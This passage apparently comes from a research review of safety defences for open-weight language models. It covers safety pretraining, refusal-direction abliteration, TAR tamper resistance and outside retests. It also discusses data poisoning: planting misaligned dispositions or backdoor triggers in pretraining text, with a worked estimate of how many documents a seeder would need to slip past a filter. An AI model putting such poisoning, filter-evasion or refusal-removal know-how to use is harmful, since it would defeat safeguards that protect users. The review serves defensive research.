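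### Putting safety into the pretraining data

The two 1.7-billion-parameter models came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who wanted models to read about harmful subjects in a safer form. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for harm, then used it in several ways:

- They kept text with a score of 0 as it was.
- They had a language model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the dangers or the history. In one example, a web page about lynching postcards became a conversation between a parent and a child.
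- They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- They rewrote these refusals as articles and lessons on ethics.
- They inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

After training, a search program can also compare several possible continuations while the model writes and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. Anyone who runs the model can leave this program out, just as they can switch off an external filter.

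After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave the models ordinary post-training that included safety examples. Nearly all harmful requests then failed, regardless of which data a model had been pretrained on. The models differed after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
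|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics lessons added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the marker | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues infer that a model has to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The test here measures whether the model complies, which takes no specialist knowledge, so this finding doesn't contradict the biology results.

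Introducing the marker in pretraining also worked better than introducing it later. After the mathematics training, about 8 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the marker had been introduced in pretraining, compared with about 30 per cent when it was first introduced in post-training. Timing may not be the only reason, since pretraining also gives the model far more examples of the marker.

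The main weakness of the evidence is that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data. Their results are relevant to a business that tunes a model for its own work, but they don't show what happens when someone tries to remove the safety training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data, but this doesn't settle the question because they describe their test model only as filtered, which may not mean it was trained with the full method.

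In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested which ingredients survive deliberate removal of refusals. They took six of Maini and colleagues' models, each trained with a different mix of ingredients, and four other open-weight models. They made a second version of each by erasing a direction from its activations, which gave 20 models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether it refused each one.

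The model trained on safe and rewritten text alone initially refused more harmful prompts than any other model, but lost many of those refusals after the erasure. Adding either refusal conversations or the marker reduced the loss. The model with all the ingredients lost the least and still refused most harmful prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of safety signals is harder to erase because it spreads across more of the model's activations, though they did not measure that spread directly. They also describe training on refusals alone as fragile, but none of the six models was trained that way.

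Agnihotri and colleagues' attack may also have been weak. They say they subtracted the harmful prompts' average activations from the harmful group, and the harmless prompts' average from the harmless group, before looking for the direction in which activations varied most. If their code does this, it discards the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. That could explain why Qwen3-14B lost no refusals, even though Halloran's erasure removed most of them from the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The test also used only 50 prompts, so a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and small differences between ingredients mean little.

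### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to protect a finished model is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard. Then they repeatedly simulated an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, measured how the attacked copy behaved, and adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would achieve less. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

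λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

L₁ is high when the attacked copy behaves badly, and E is the average over a set of simulated attacks. L₂ is high when the model loses its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each goal counts.

The choice of L₁ matters a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximise the attacker's training error, but the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. To suppress dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, and that uncertainty eventually held for all 64 steps.

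They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average exam scores in per cent, where guessing gives 25. The general knowledge score, measured before any attack, covers the parts of MMLU unrelated to the dangerous subject.

| Dangerous subject | Score after attack, no defence | Score after attack, TAR | General knowledge, no defence / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
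| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so TAR's good averages overstate its protection. In biology, six of the 26 attacks brought the score above 50 per cent, and the best reached 68, almost the level of the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. The defence also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 points.

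TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Defences like TAR have generally done worse when other people tested them. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences tested by outsiders lasted only several hundred training steps. The different units exaggerate the gap, because one step can process many examples. O'Brien and colleagues list the attacks in the TAR paper as using up to 500 steps and up to 128 examples per step. A run at both limits would process 64,000 examples, so an attack of several hundred steps can involve tens of thousands of examples.

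Direct retests are better evidence of a gap. According to O'Brien and colleagues, separate teams led by Che and Qi found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing markedly less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues list no fine-tuning attack by Che's team that ran for more than 16 steps. The 10,000-step result for filtering deserves some of the same caution, because the people who built the filtered models also designed the attacks. Casper and O'Brien, who call for outside testing in the review, also co-wrote that study.

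Studies from 2026 found such defences weak even against changes that need no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports substantial increases in harmful replies from three models, including one made by safety pretraining. The increase in that last model is another reason to doubt that the full method of Maini and colleagues is as hard to undo as Agnihotri and colleagues found.

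TAR held up better than SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It isn't clear by how much, because Kuo and colleagues report TAR's result on one benchmark as 33 per cent in one table and 77 per cent in another.

### What the defences would do to a seeded disposition

Nobody has planted a disposition in a model's pretraining text and then tested whether one of these defences can contain it. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they filtered an ordinary corpus with no planted documents.

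In principle, filtering is the most complete defence against seeding. If the filter catches every planted page, the model never learns the disposition, so removing its safety training cannot bring it back. But the filter has to recognise those pages. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from thousands of labelled papers whose authors had no reason to hide their subject, whereas a seeder can avoid obvious terms and test drafts against any public filter.

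Even a filter that catches 98 per cent of planted pages would work much better against broad dispositions than against simple triggers. Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents made up 1 per cent of the corpus, and such a filter would cut that to 0.02 per cent, probably too little to matter. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger for gibberish. A seeder could expect that many to get through by publishing

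250 / 0.02 = 12,500 documents,

if the developer collected them all.

Adding documents about aligned AI to the pretraining text is the defence with the best direct evidence. Tice and colleagues found that these documents complement post-training, and they saw no obvious need to filter the rest of the corpus. But they never mixed aligned and misaligned documents in one model's training data, so the idea that good examples would outweigh planted bad ones is only an inference. In tests, the aligned documents did not consistently protect models against fine-tuning on bad advice.

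Maini and colleagues' marker might help with planted text that the harm classifier recognises, because the model would learn to associate the planted conduct with the marker. It could also let an attacker trigger that conduct, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can put the marker in a prompt. Nobody has tested whether this would bring out a planted disposition, but in the quarantine-token experiment, fine-tuned models behaved worse when the prompt merely described the special mode in plain English.

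No one has measured TAR's effect on dispositions. If safety training were suppressing a planted disposition, TAR might keep it suppressed through more fine-tuning, and whoever planted it would gain less from people who remove the model's safety training. TAR would not affect a disposition already visible in the released model. TAR also needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, and a developer who had examples of a planted disposition could just train against it, as Souly and colleagues did with their planted switch to German.
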